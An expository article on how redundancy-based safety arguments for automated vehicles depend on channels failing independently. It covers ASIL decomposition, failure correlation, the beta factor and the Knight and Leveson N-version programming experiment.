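# Independence assumptions and common-cause failure in safety arguments for autonomous systems

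## How a safety argument is split across redundant channels

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one part, or channel, that can perform the same safety task, so that the task can still be done if one fails. An automated car may have a camera channel and a radar channel, for example, either of which can trigger the brakes. Builders of such vehicles often argue that the vehicle is safe because its channels are unlikely to fail together. By this reasoning, if each channel misses one hazard in a thousand, both will miss only one in a million.

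Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one channel does not change the probability that the other fails. A common-cause failure occurs when a single event or root cause makes two or more channels fail. If a camera and a radar each miss one hazard in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard one time in a million. If they always miss the same hazards, the pair will miss one in a thousand, and the second sensor will add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between these two rates, and the safety of the vehicle depends on where.

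### The driving pipeline and the safety case

An automated driving system works as a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw signals. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and estimates where the lane runs. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software translates the plan into steering and braking. Errors pass down the pipeline, so the planning software cannot avoid a pedestrian that the perception software never reported. In *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sari and Reuss (2019) discuss how to divide safety requirements along this pipeline, from the sensors to the decision algorithms. A channel may cover the whole pipeline or only part of it.

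A safety case is the documented argument, with evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. Measuring the failure rate of a finished car by test driving would take a substantial fleet and many years. If the design is redundant, engineers can gather evidence for the safety case faster by measuring each channel on much less data and calculating the failure rate of the whole system.

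### Faults, failures and performance insufficiencies

A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. A failure is the part's loss of the ability to do what it is required to do. The consultancy exida illustrates the definitions in the international standard ISO 26262 with software that calculates a vehicle's speed. An unhandled numerical overflow is the fault, and the resulting invalid speed is the failure.

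Hardware failures can be random. A logic gate may give a wrong value for one cycle or stick at one value permanently, and engineers can attach a rate to such events. The usual unit is the FIT (failures in time), one failure per 10⁹ hours. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or coding, and they recur in every copy of the product whenever the triggering conditions recur. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, puts most software errors in this class. According to Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, engineers working under ISO 26262 rely on a disciplined development process to prevent systematic failures and do not estimate their probability.

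Perception can also suffer from performance insufficiencies, where a component works as built but cannot cope with some situation. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a longitudinal error of at most one metre. No current perception system meets this with certainty, and intensive testing will always turn up violations, even when there is no broken chip or bug to repair. This is normal for learned components. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, hold that designers must assume such a component will periodically fail.

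A flipped bit, a software crash and a misclassified shadow can all cause the same needless emergency stop, but the standards treat these causes separately. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers performance insufficiencies.

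### Integrity levels and decomposition

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. As Schildbach explains, engineers rate a hazardous event for exposure (how often the driving situation arises, E0 to E4), severity (up to S3, fatal injuries) and controllability (up to C3, where an average driver could hardly prevent the harm). They then add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or any zero among the three, gives QM ("quality management"), which requires only ordinary good engineering. An automated car often has no driver ready to step in, so engineers generally rate controllability C3, which results in high ASILs.

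Hardware and software inherit the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the safety requirement they implement, and that level sets how rigorously engineers must work. Salay and colleagues list independent parallel redundancy in software among the techniques in ISO 26262. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

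In ASIL decomposition, engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones that have lower ASILs, and allocate these to separate elements of the design. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the usual reasons. An element may be too complex for the rigour of a high ASIL, the work may cost too much, or the element may come from a project that never followed ISO 26262.

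An ASIL D requirement can be split in three ways. In a label such as ASIL B(D), the letter in brackets is the level of the original requirement. In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) tried all three splits on a controller that must never start a certain motor above a set vehicle speed.

| Split of ASIL D | In Favaro and Piovesan's motor controller |
|---|---|
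| D(D) with QM(D) | A small, separate safety element at D cuts off the motor driver above the speed limit; the main processor needs only QM |
| B(D) with B(D) | Two roughly equivalent processors run diverse software; prohibitively expensive |
| C(D) with A(D) | The main processor carries most of the burden; a simple, cheap safety element backs it up |

ASIL decomposition requires that each element can satisfy the original requirement by itself and that the elements are sufficiently independent. In the standard, sufficient independence means that no dependent failure, whether from a common cause or from one element causing the other to fail, would violate the safety requirement. This differs from statistical independence, and engineers judge it by analysing the design, without having to estimate a joint probability. Sari and Reuss note that if engineers cannot show sufficient independence,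 both elements keep the initial ASIL.

These rules belong to the second edition, which ISO (2018) has marked for revision. The third edition is not yet in force. ISO closed the comment period on a working draft of Part 9, which contains the decomposition rules, on 3 March 2026. It opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026. The certification company UL, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), expected publication in 2027.

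### Why decomposition is not multiplication

People often explain decomposition as a multiplication of probabilities. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in each of the three splits of ASIL D add up to four, just as exponents add when powers of ten are multiplied. The integrity levels in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, encourage this reading because they correspond to bands of probability. Level 2 allows between one failure in a hundred demands and one in a thousand, and level 4 between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Two independent level 2 channels would therefore multiply out to level 4 or better.

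Under ISO 26262, decomposition lowers the rigour of development, and with it the defence against systematic failures, to which the standard attaches no probability. It does not change the targets for random hardware failure. Schildbach gives the target as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B, and a B(D) element must still meet the ASIL D figure. According to FS Micro's *Article #56*, even a QM(D) part keeps the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures. Favaro and Piovesan's list of ten misconceptions includes the ideas that decomposition "is primarily about random failures" and that it relaxes the hardware targets.

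A decomposed ASIL D requirement does not show that anyone has justified multiplying the channels' small failure probabilities together. That multiplication is a separate argument about how often the channels actually fail, and it needs its own support.

Engineers have nonetheless applied the hardware reasoning to learned components. For hardware, the standard treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe because it is so improbable. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, suggest that wrong outputs from three or more redundant learned components could count as safe on the same grounds, if the components work independently. To support this independence, they ask for diversity, through either different inputs or different models, training data and development teams. They also describe an asymmetric design in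 which a monitor, which watches the network at run time, takes on the full ASIL while the network needs only QM. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) invokes decomposition by redundancy and diversity for driving systems built on transformers, the network design behind current language models.

### An example: braking for a stopped vehicle

Suppose a car must brake for a vehicle standing in its lane while its driver is not watching the road. Engineers score the hazard E4, S3 and C3, which makes the requirement ASIL D. They allocate it to a camera channel and a radar channel, each at ASIL B(D). Each channel has its own sensor, object-tracking software and check on the distance ahead, and each sends its own braking request. A fusion rule, the logic that combines the outputs of several channels into one decision, applies the brakes if either channel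 requests braking.

The allocation settles how carefully the two teams must specify, program and test. It leaves open how often the car will fail to brake, and a target for that has to come from an estimate of risk. Werling and colleagues derive one for a similar scenario, a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, with numbers they chose for clarity more than realism. The scenario arises once in 50 hours of operation. If the car does not react it always crashes, and one such crash in ten is fatal. They allow one fatal event in 10⁹ hours from this source, so the permissible probability of failure per encounter is

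10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

To show this for the car as a whole would take about two million encounters without a failure, which no test programme could stage.

Suppose the camera misses the vehicle with probability p₁ and the radar misses it with probability p₂. The car fails to brake only if both miss, which happens with probability p₁ × p₂ if the misses are independent. Two equally good channels meet the target if each misses about once in 1,400 encounters (7 × 10⁻⁴). By the statistical rule that gave two million, about 1,400 encounters without a miss are enough for each channel. The same tests can cover both channels and might take only a few weeks on a test track.

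Werling and colleagues make the same move with three channels (camera, lidar and radar) and a fusion rule that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In a sample of 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and on the assumption of independence the vote fails with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

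Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many. The saving comes from the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Without it, 1,000 encounters support a failure rate of only about one in a thousand for the vote, even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian. Werling and colleagues justify the assumption by the sensors' different physical principles and adopt it only for a "first analysis"; their full method models the dependence between channels.

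### The four premises

Written out, the argument for the camera and the radar has four premises:

1. Each channel alone can meet the requirement.
2. Each channel fails rarely.
3. The failures of the channels are independent, or nearly so.
4. The fusion rule acts correctly whenever one channel is right.

The conclusion is that the system fails about as rarely as the product of the channels' failure rates.

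ISO 26262 allows decomposition only if each channel is adequate on its own. Werling and colleagues concede that their sensor channels do not meet this condition, because performance insufficiencies will sometimes cause each one to miss an object it is required to detect. They conclude that each channel must keep the original ASIL despite the redundancy. They regard this as a limitation of the standard and suggest that a revised version could allow a numerical analysis instead.

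Low failure rates are easier to establish, but each rate applies only to a particular mix of situations. A thousand encounters in dry weather, for example, provide little evidence of how a system will perform in sleet. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set may under-represent safety-critical cases, which are often rare, and that the error rate in operation can differ from even an accurate estimate.

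The premise about fusion depends on whether the error is a miss (failing to report a real hazard) or a false alarm (reporting a hazard that is not there). The "either" rule needs only one correct channel to prevent a miss, but it also lets either channel brake the car unnecessarily. Designers who want protection against both errors use voting, as BMW's engineers did, but a two-out-of-three vote needs two correct channels. All the channels also depend on a single voter. Werling and colleagues assume that it works exactly as specified because it is simple.

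The numerical argument relies mostly on independence. Engineers look for shared causes of faults through a dependent failure analysis. For performance insufficiencies, a passage of ISO 21448 quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) allows developers to reduce the validation targets when a hazard requires several insufficiencies to coincide, "subject to independence considerations". Here, unlike in decomposition, the amount of evidence a developer must produce depends on whether the channels miss the same things. Werling and colleagues write that different sensor principles can often reduce the influence of common factors but not remove it entirely. They give the example of a stationary object, which radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes fail to distinguish from the background.

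## What independence means and what weak correlation costs

Engineers call redundant channels "independent" in at least four senses:

- Separate development: different people built the channels, or built them with different code, data, hardware or methods.
- Freedom from interference: a fault in one channel cannot spread to the other.
- Statistical independence: one channel's failure does not change the other's probability of failing, as the multiplication requires.
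- Independence given the conditions: the failures are statistically independent within any fixed set of circumstances, such as heavy rain at night, though perhaps not over all driving taken together.

None of the other three properties implies statistical independence.

### Separate development and freedom from interference

Papers on vehicle safety often use "independence" to mean separate development. In the following two designs, the independence lies in the layout. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle with two "distinct and independent perception paths", one that relies on AI and a deterministic fallback that does not. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* proposes a network with several encoders, which turn raw sensor signals into internal features, and compares the independence of the encoder branches to the freedom from common-cause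 failures in ISO 26262.

Two companies could write pedestrian detectors without sharing any code, and both detectors might still miss people in dark clothes on unlit roads more often than they miss people at noon. If one detector misses someone, the scene is probably hard, so the other is more likely than usual to miss them too.

In ISO 26262, freedom from interference means the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascade, which Rausand's *Risk Assessment* compares to falling dominoes, one item fails and shifts its load to its neighbours, which then fail too. Separate power supplies and processors help prevent this, but they do not protect against a cause that reaches both channels from outside. Two cameras with separate power and computers cannot disturb each other, but a low sun can blind both. Rausand divides such a shared cause into a root cause,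 here the sun, and a coupling factor, here the fact that both cameras face it.

### Independence given the conditions

Suppose that one encounter in 100 takes place in dense fog. In fog each of two channels misses one hazard in 100, and in clear air neither misses any. Suppose also that within the fog the misses are independent. Over all driving, each channel then misses 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ of hazards, and the product rule predicts that both miss the same hazard with probability 10⁻⁸. The true figure is the probability of fog times the probability that both miss in fog:

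10⁻² × (10⁻² × 10⁻²) = 10⁻⁶.

The pair fails at 100 times the product of the two channels' failure rates, although neither channel affects the other and their misses in fog are independent. The dependence comes entirely from averaging over weather conditions, some of which are hard for both channels.

In general, let p₁(s) and p₂(s) be the failure probabilities of the two channels under conditions s. If the failures are independent given s, the joint failure probability over all driving is

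P = p₁p₂ + Cov(p₁(s), p₂(s)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the averages and the covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together as conditions change. It is positive if the channels tend to find the same conditions hard. If they have trouble in opposite conditions it is negative, and the pair does better than the product. Designers who combine different kinds of sensor are hoping for the negative case, or at least for a covariance near zero.

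Werling and colleagues build their full method around this problem. Their experiments showed that sensor performance depends strongly on the scenario, so they treat the scenario itself as a common cause and estimate each channel's performance separately within it, for example given that the object ahead is stationary. They call this an important first step. The method covers only the conditions that the engineers thought to include, and several conditions can act at once. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and reduces tyre grip, so a model that treats rain and road friction as independent could underestimate the risk. For this reason, Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak factor in the model if it affects several channels.

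### The cost of a small correlation

A single number can describe how far two channels fail together. Let X₁ equal 1 if the first channel fails and 0 if it works, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. Suppose each channel fails with probability p. Then each variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only if both channels fail, so its mean is the joint failure probability P. As Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, point out, the covariance of the two variables, P − p², is zero if the failures are independent. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) gives the Pearson correlation ρ, here called the failure correlation. Rearranged, this is

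P = p² + ρp(1 − p).

For yes-or-no variables like these, zero correlation is equivalent to independence. If failures are rare, p² is far smaller than p, and the second term is larger than the first once ρ exceeds roughly p. A correlation is therefore negligible only if it is small compared with the failure probability.

Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the probability that one channel fails when the other already has. When failures are rare and ρ is well above p, this is roughly ρ. A correlation of 0.01 then means that when one channel fails, the other fails too about one time in 100.

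*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) makes a typical argument for multiplying failure probabilities. Weast, who worked at the chipmaker Intel, proposes building one car that can drive safely on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone, then combining the two systems in a single vehicle. If mud covers the front camera, the radar and lidar subsystem can keep driving. This example supports having separate channels, but Weast also treats the subsystems as statistically independent and squares their failure probability. Two subsystems that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would then fail together once in 10⁸ hours, ten times the goal of 10⁷ hours.

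As in the braking example, assuming independence is appealing because it reduces the testing needed. The formulas of Gottschalk and colleagues give about 300 million failure-free hours to show a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence. With two independent subsystems, each needs to meet only 10⁻⁴, which takes about 37,000 hours per subsystem.

Weast's figures correspond to p = 10⁻⁴ per hour. The table shows what various correlations do to them.

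| Failure correlation ρ | Both fail, per hour | Mean time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 0.0009 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 0.6 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 hours |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |

The pair meets the goal of 10⁷ hours only if the correlation stays below about 0.0009. At 0.01, which most statisticians would consider negligible, the pair fails about 100 times as often as independent subsystems would and misses the goal by a factor of ten. At 0.6, close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image-classifying neural networks, adding the second subsystem less than doubles the time between failures. Weast estimates that human drivers have one injury crash in about 50,000 hours, so if every joint failure caused a crash, this car would do worse than human drivers.

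The hour is an arbitrary unit. Multiplying hourly probabilities counts two failures as simultaneous if they occur anywhere within the same hour, which is pessimistic for failures that last a second or two. The correlation ρ also depends on the unit, so an engineer who measures it on single images cannot use it directly in a formula where p is a probability per hour.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have long had a simple model for common-cause failures. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit it to Fleming and describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. The model splits the failure rate λ of each component into a part for failures that strike it alone and a part for events that strike the whole redundant group. The beta factor is the common share:

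β = λ(common) ÷ λ.

The same idea works for a failure probability per encounter. With probability βp an event disables both channels, and any remaining failures are independent. For small p, the pair fails with probability

P ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

The exact correlation is ρ = β(1 − p) ÷ (1 − βp). When failures are rare, ρ is almost equal to β, so a beta factor of 5% means a failure correlation of about 0.05.

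Lagos and Ávila give 1% to 10% as the general range of β for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values if the components share their environment, design or maintenance. If each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴, that range puts the joint failure probability between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, or 100 to 1,000 times the product. An argument that just squares 10⁻⁴ is therefore unusually optimistic by the standards of conventional hardware. Under the model, if β stays the same, making each channel ten times as reliable makes the pair only about ten times as reliable, whereas the product rule gives a factor of 100.

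Engineers seldom have enough joint failures to measure β directly, so under IEC 61508 they estimate it from a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, describes the checklist as 37 scored questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes. The method is in an informative annex of Part 6 and covers only hardware-related failures, so a good score is not evidence that a camera algorithm and a lidar algorithm will miss different pedestrians.

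A beta factor estimated from pairs of components also describes only pairs. Lagos and Ávila set several failure models to the same pairwise beta factor of 20% and applied them to systems of 30 components. The average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6.0, depending on the model. A designer who adds a third or fourth channel in the hope that at least one will work cannot calculate the benefit from pairwise correlations alone.

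### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Some bounds on a system's failure probability require no assumption about how its parts fail together. If the system needs every part to work, its failure probability is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. For example, a driving pipeline fails if perception, planning or braking fails, and adding the three probabilities counts every such failure at least once. If the system needs only one part to work, it fails only when all the parts fail, so its failure probability is at most that of the most reliable part.

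Assuming independence lowers the bound on a system's failure probability far more when one working part is enough than when all parts must work. Take two parts that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴. If both must work, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁴ without the assumption and 1.9999 × 10⁻⁴ with it, a negligible difference. If either one is enough, the assumption lowers the bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. A safety argument that relies on redundancy therefore needs independence, or some weaker limit on dependence, to claim a lower failure probability than that of the more reliable part alone.

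A two-out-of-three vote can fail more often than a single channel. Each wrong vote requires at least two wrong channels, so the vote's failure probability is at most half the sum of the three channels' failure probabilities. If each channel fails with probability p, this bound is 1.5p. The vote reaches it if the channels always fail in pairs and the three possible pairs are equally common. That pattern is unlikely in practice, but ruling it out requires evidence about joint failures.

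For two rare failures, the product can also understate the joint probability by much more than it can overstate it. If each failure has probability p = 10⁻⁴, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 10⁻⁴. The product is 10⁻⁸, so it is at most 10⁻⁸ too high but can be almost 10⁻⁴ too low.

### Approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replace exact independence with a weaker condition. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They call two failure events one-sided c-approximately independent if

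P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

With c = 1, the product is an upper limit on the joint probability. A larger c allows some positive dependence. The condition sets no lower limit because negative dependence only makes joint failure less likely.

They apply it to three subsystems that each judge whether the current situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. A "safety-critical miss" treats a dangerous situation as safe. A "safety-critical ghost" treats a safe situation as dangerous, which could make a fast car brake hard in front of traffic. Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs of subsystems, and each pair misses together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts,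 so the probability of either error is at most 6cp², however misses and ghosts depend on each other.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want safety-critical errors to occur in at most one of every 10⁹ hours of driving. Checking that directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving data, which is what 3.3 million cars record in a year. They write that with three approximately independent subsystems, on the order of 10⁵ hours of data is enough, and engineers can test each subsystem separately.

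The size of this saving depends on c. If p = 10⁻⁵, then 6cp² stays below 10⁻⁹ only while c is below about 1.7. For two channels with equal failure probabilities,

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p) ÷ p,

so a c of 1.7 corresponds to a failure correlation of roughly seven in a million. A correlation of 0.01 would make c about 1,000. To meet the target in spite of it, each subsystem would have to fail no more than about once in 60 million hours, and the saving would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to about 17. What looks like a mild relaxation of independence is still a very strict condition when failures are this rare.

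Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the condition with the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects. Bad weather affects cameras, but metal objects probably do not. They describe the two sensors' errors as completely uncorrelated. Cameras and lidar are a harder case because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. They argue that the errors would be of different types: the camera might miss an object, while the lidar might report a ghost because particles in the air reflect its light. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, they still expect approximate independence. They add that subsystems affected by fog will make the car drive slowly, so even a needless emergency stop would not be dangerous.

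This reasoning makes it plausible that the sensors often fail for different reasons, but it does not give a value for c. The argument about cameras and lidar holds only to the extent that fog causes lidar to produce ghosts rather than misses. The point about slow driving applies to ghosts, not to shared misses. Werling and colleagues say stationary objects might be harder than moving ones for several sensors to detect, so these objects could cause shared misses in any weather.

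### Mobileye's separate channels today

Mobileye's current design has two main subsystems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye says that dividing the system by sensor type increases independence "in the sense that" the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities. This is the exact product rule, without the factor c. Mobileye also adds what it calls algorithmic redundancy within each subsystem. For example, it detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in a single camera image and by triangulating between several cameras, which are different methods that use the same type of sensor.

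Mobileye calls its overall approach True Redundancy. Each subsystem, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, senses everything and builds its own full model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with designs in which cameras and radar or lidar each sense only some elements and software merges the results into a single model. Mobileye has built two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. These vehicles are good evidence that each channel can drive by itself, but much weaker evidence of how often both would fail at the same moment, since each drives without the other.

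Mobileye nevertheless estimates that validating its own approach takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a conventional merged system. Mobileye's earlier post *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* made the same comparison but gave the larger figure as "millions". The current numbers fit Weast's calculation, which multiplies 10⁴ hours for each subsystem to get 10⁸ hours for the pair. With a failure correlation of 0.01, the same pair would reach only 10⁶ hours.

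*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Mobileye's two leaders, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, makes the independence assumption explicit. It considers three systems that each fail with probability at most ε. If their errors are independent, a majority vote fails with probability on the order of ε². A majority vote does not work for questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers. For these questions, the presentation proposes Primary-Guardian-Fallback fusion. A primary system proposes a lane, a guardian checks whether the proposal is valid, and the car uses the fallback system's answer if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye illustrates the roles with camera, radar and lidar, and notes that for a yes-or-no decision such as braking, the scheme gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote.

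Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that this scheme also fails with probability on the order of ε² if the failures are independent. As with the vote, the car ends up with a wrong lane only if two of the three systems err. Either the guardian accepts a wrong proposal from the primary, or the guardian rejects the proposal, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong too. Without independence, the bound for voting applies here as well, and the fused system could fail with probability as high as 1.5ε.

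## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Running several copies of a program gives no protection against a bug, because every copy has it. In the late 1970s Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming instead. Several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. The programs, or versions, run in parallel as channels, and a voter takes the majority answer. The hope is that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

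A faulty program fails every time it receives certain inputs. Engineers can still give it a failure probability because nobody knows which input will come next, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. The probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs that the program gets wrong. Two versions fail together when they receive an input that both get wrong.

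### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that used simulated radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program had to check 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

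The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of tests for each program to avoid filtering out common faults. They then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. They estimated that the million inputs correspond to about 20 years of use, if the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes.

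The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs (just under 1%), and the average failure probability was about 0.0007. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
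| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, three or more versions should have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence.

Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so shared classes do not explain the result. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently at the same rates, they would probably not have failed together even once. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59.

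Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of the faults involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs used numbers with limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings. If so, testing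 makes each version more reliable, but common faults make up a larger share of those that remain.

### The objections and the reply

Avizienis (University of California, Los Angeles) and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph disputed Knight and Leveson's result for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment said their own experiments had produced different results. In a flight-control study at UCLA, Avizienis and Lyu found only one identical pair among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates for that study nor a test of independence.

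Another objection was that the students had programmed casually, without a prescribed method or enough testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students' programs were much more reliable than those from the earlier UCLA experiments, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments. They concede that this comparison may be unfair, since Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also mention that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as one by a student with no professional experience.

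The critics also thought the task was too small to allow diversity, because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

Joseph objected to counting a vote as failed whenever most versions are wrong, since the wrong versions might all give different answers and the voter would detect the disagreement. This objection has some merit for systems that can stop safely when their channels disagree, but it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no output, such as whether to brake, because any two wrong answers are then the same.

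The strongest evidence against the critics is a later NASA experiment with 20 versions. Its teams used a method close to UCLA's, Kelly took part, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) reports that using three versions there instead of one reduced failures, on average, only by a factor of four. When a sensor broke and the programs had to work out which one, two quite different faults often caused failures at the same moment.

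But the critics were right that the development process matters. In a later flight-control experiment, Lyu and He used a stricter process with more testing. Fewer versions shared faults, and the average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single version. Bishop still concludes that common faults seriously limit what N-version programming can achieve.

### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

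Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can write programs whose failures are dependent. They consider all the programs that different people might write to a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. They then draw two programs at random, and one input at random from those that occur in use.

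On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The two draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

P = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. This is the same effect as in the fog example, with single inputs in place of weather conditions.

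Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and that no program fails on the rest. Each version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the product rule predicts a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The true value is

0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴,

which is 100 times the product. Once the first version has failed, the input must be one of the difficult ones, and on those the second version fails one time in ten. Adding a third version and taking a majority vote gives a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, only about 3.6 times better than a single version.

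Even on the difficult inputs in this example, nine programs in ten are right. Eckhardt and Lee stress that low difficulty does not imply independence, because the departure from independence depends on how much θ varies. In one of their examples, no program fails on any of 99% of the inputs, θ is at most 0.1 on the rest, and the average version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. A designer who assumed independence would order five versions to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below 10⁻⁹, but 17 are needed. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

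These formulas are averages over all possible pairs of versions. Two particular versions can fail together less often than the product of their individual failure rates, for example if they fail on entirely different inputs. An engineer with two finished channels therefore cannot calculate their joint failure rate from the model, and has to measure or bound it.

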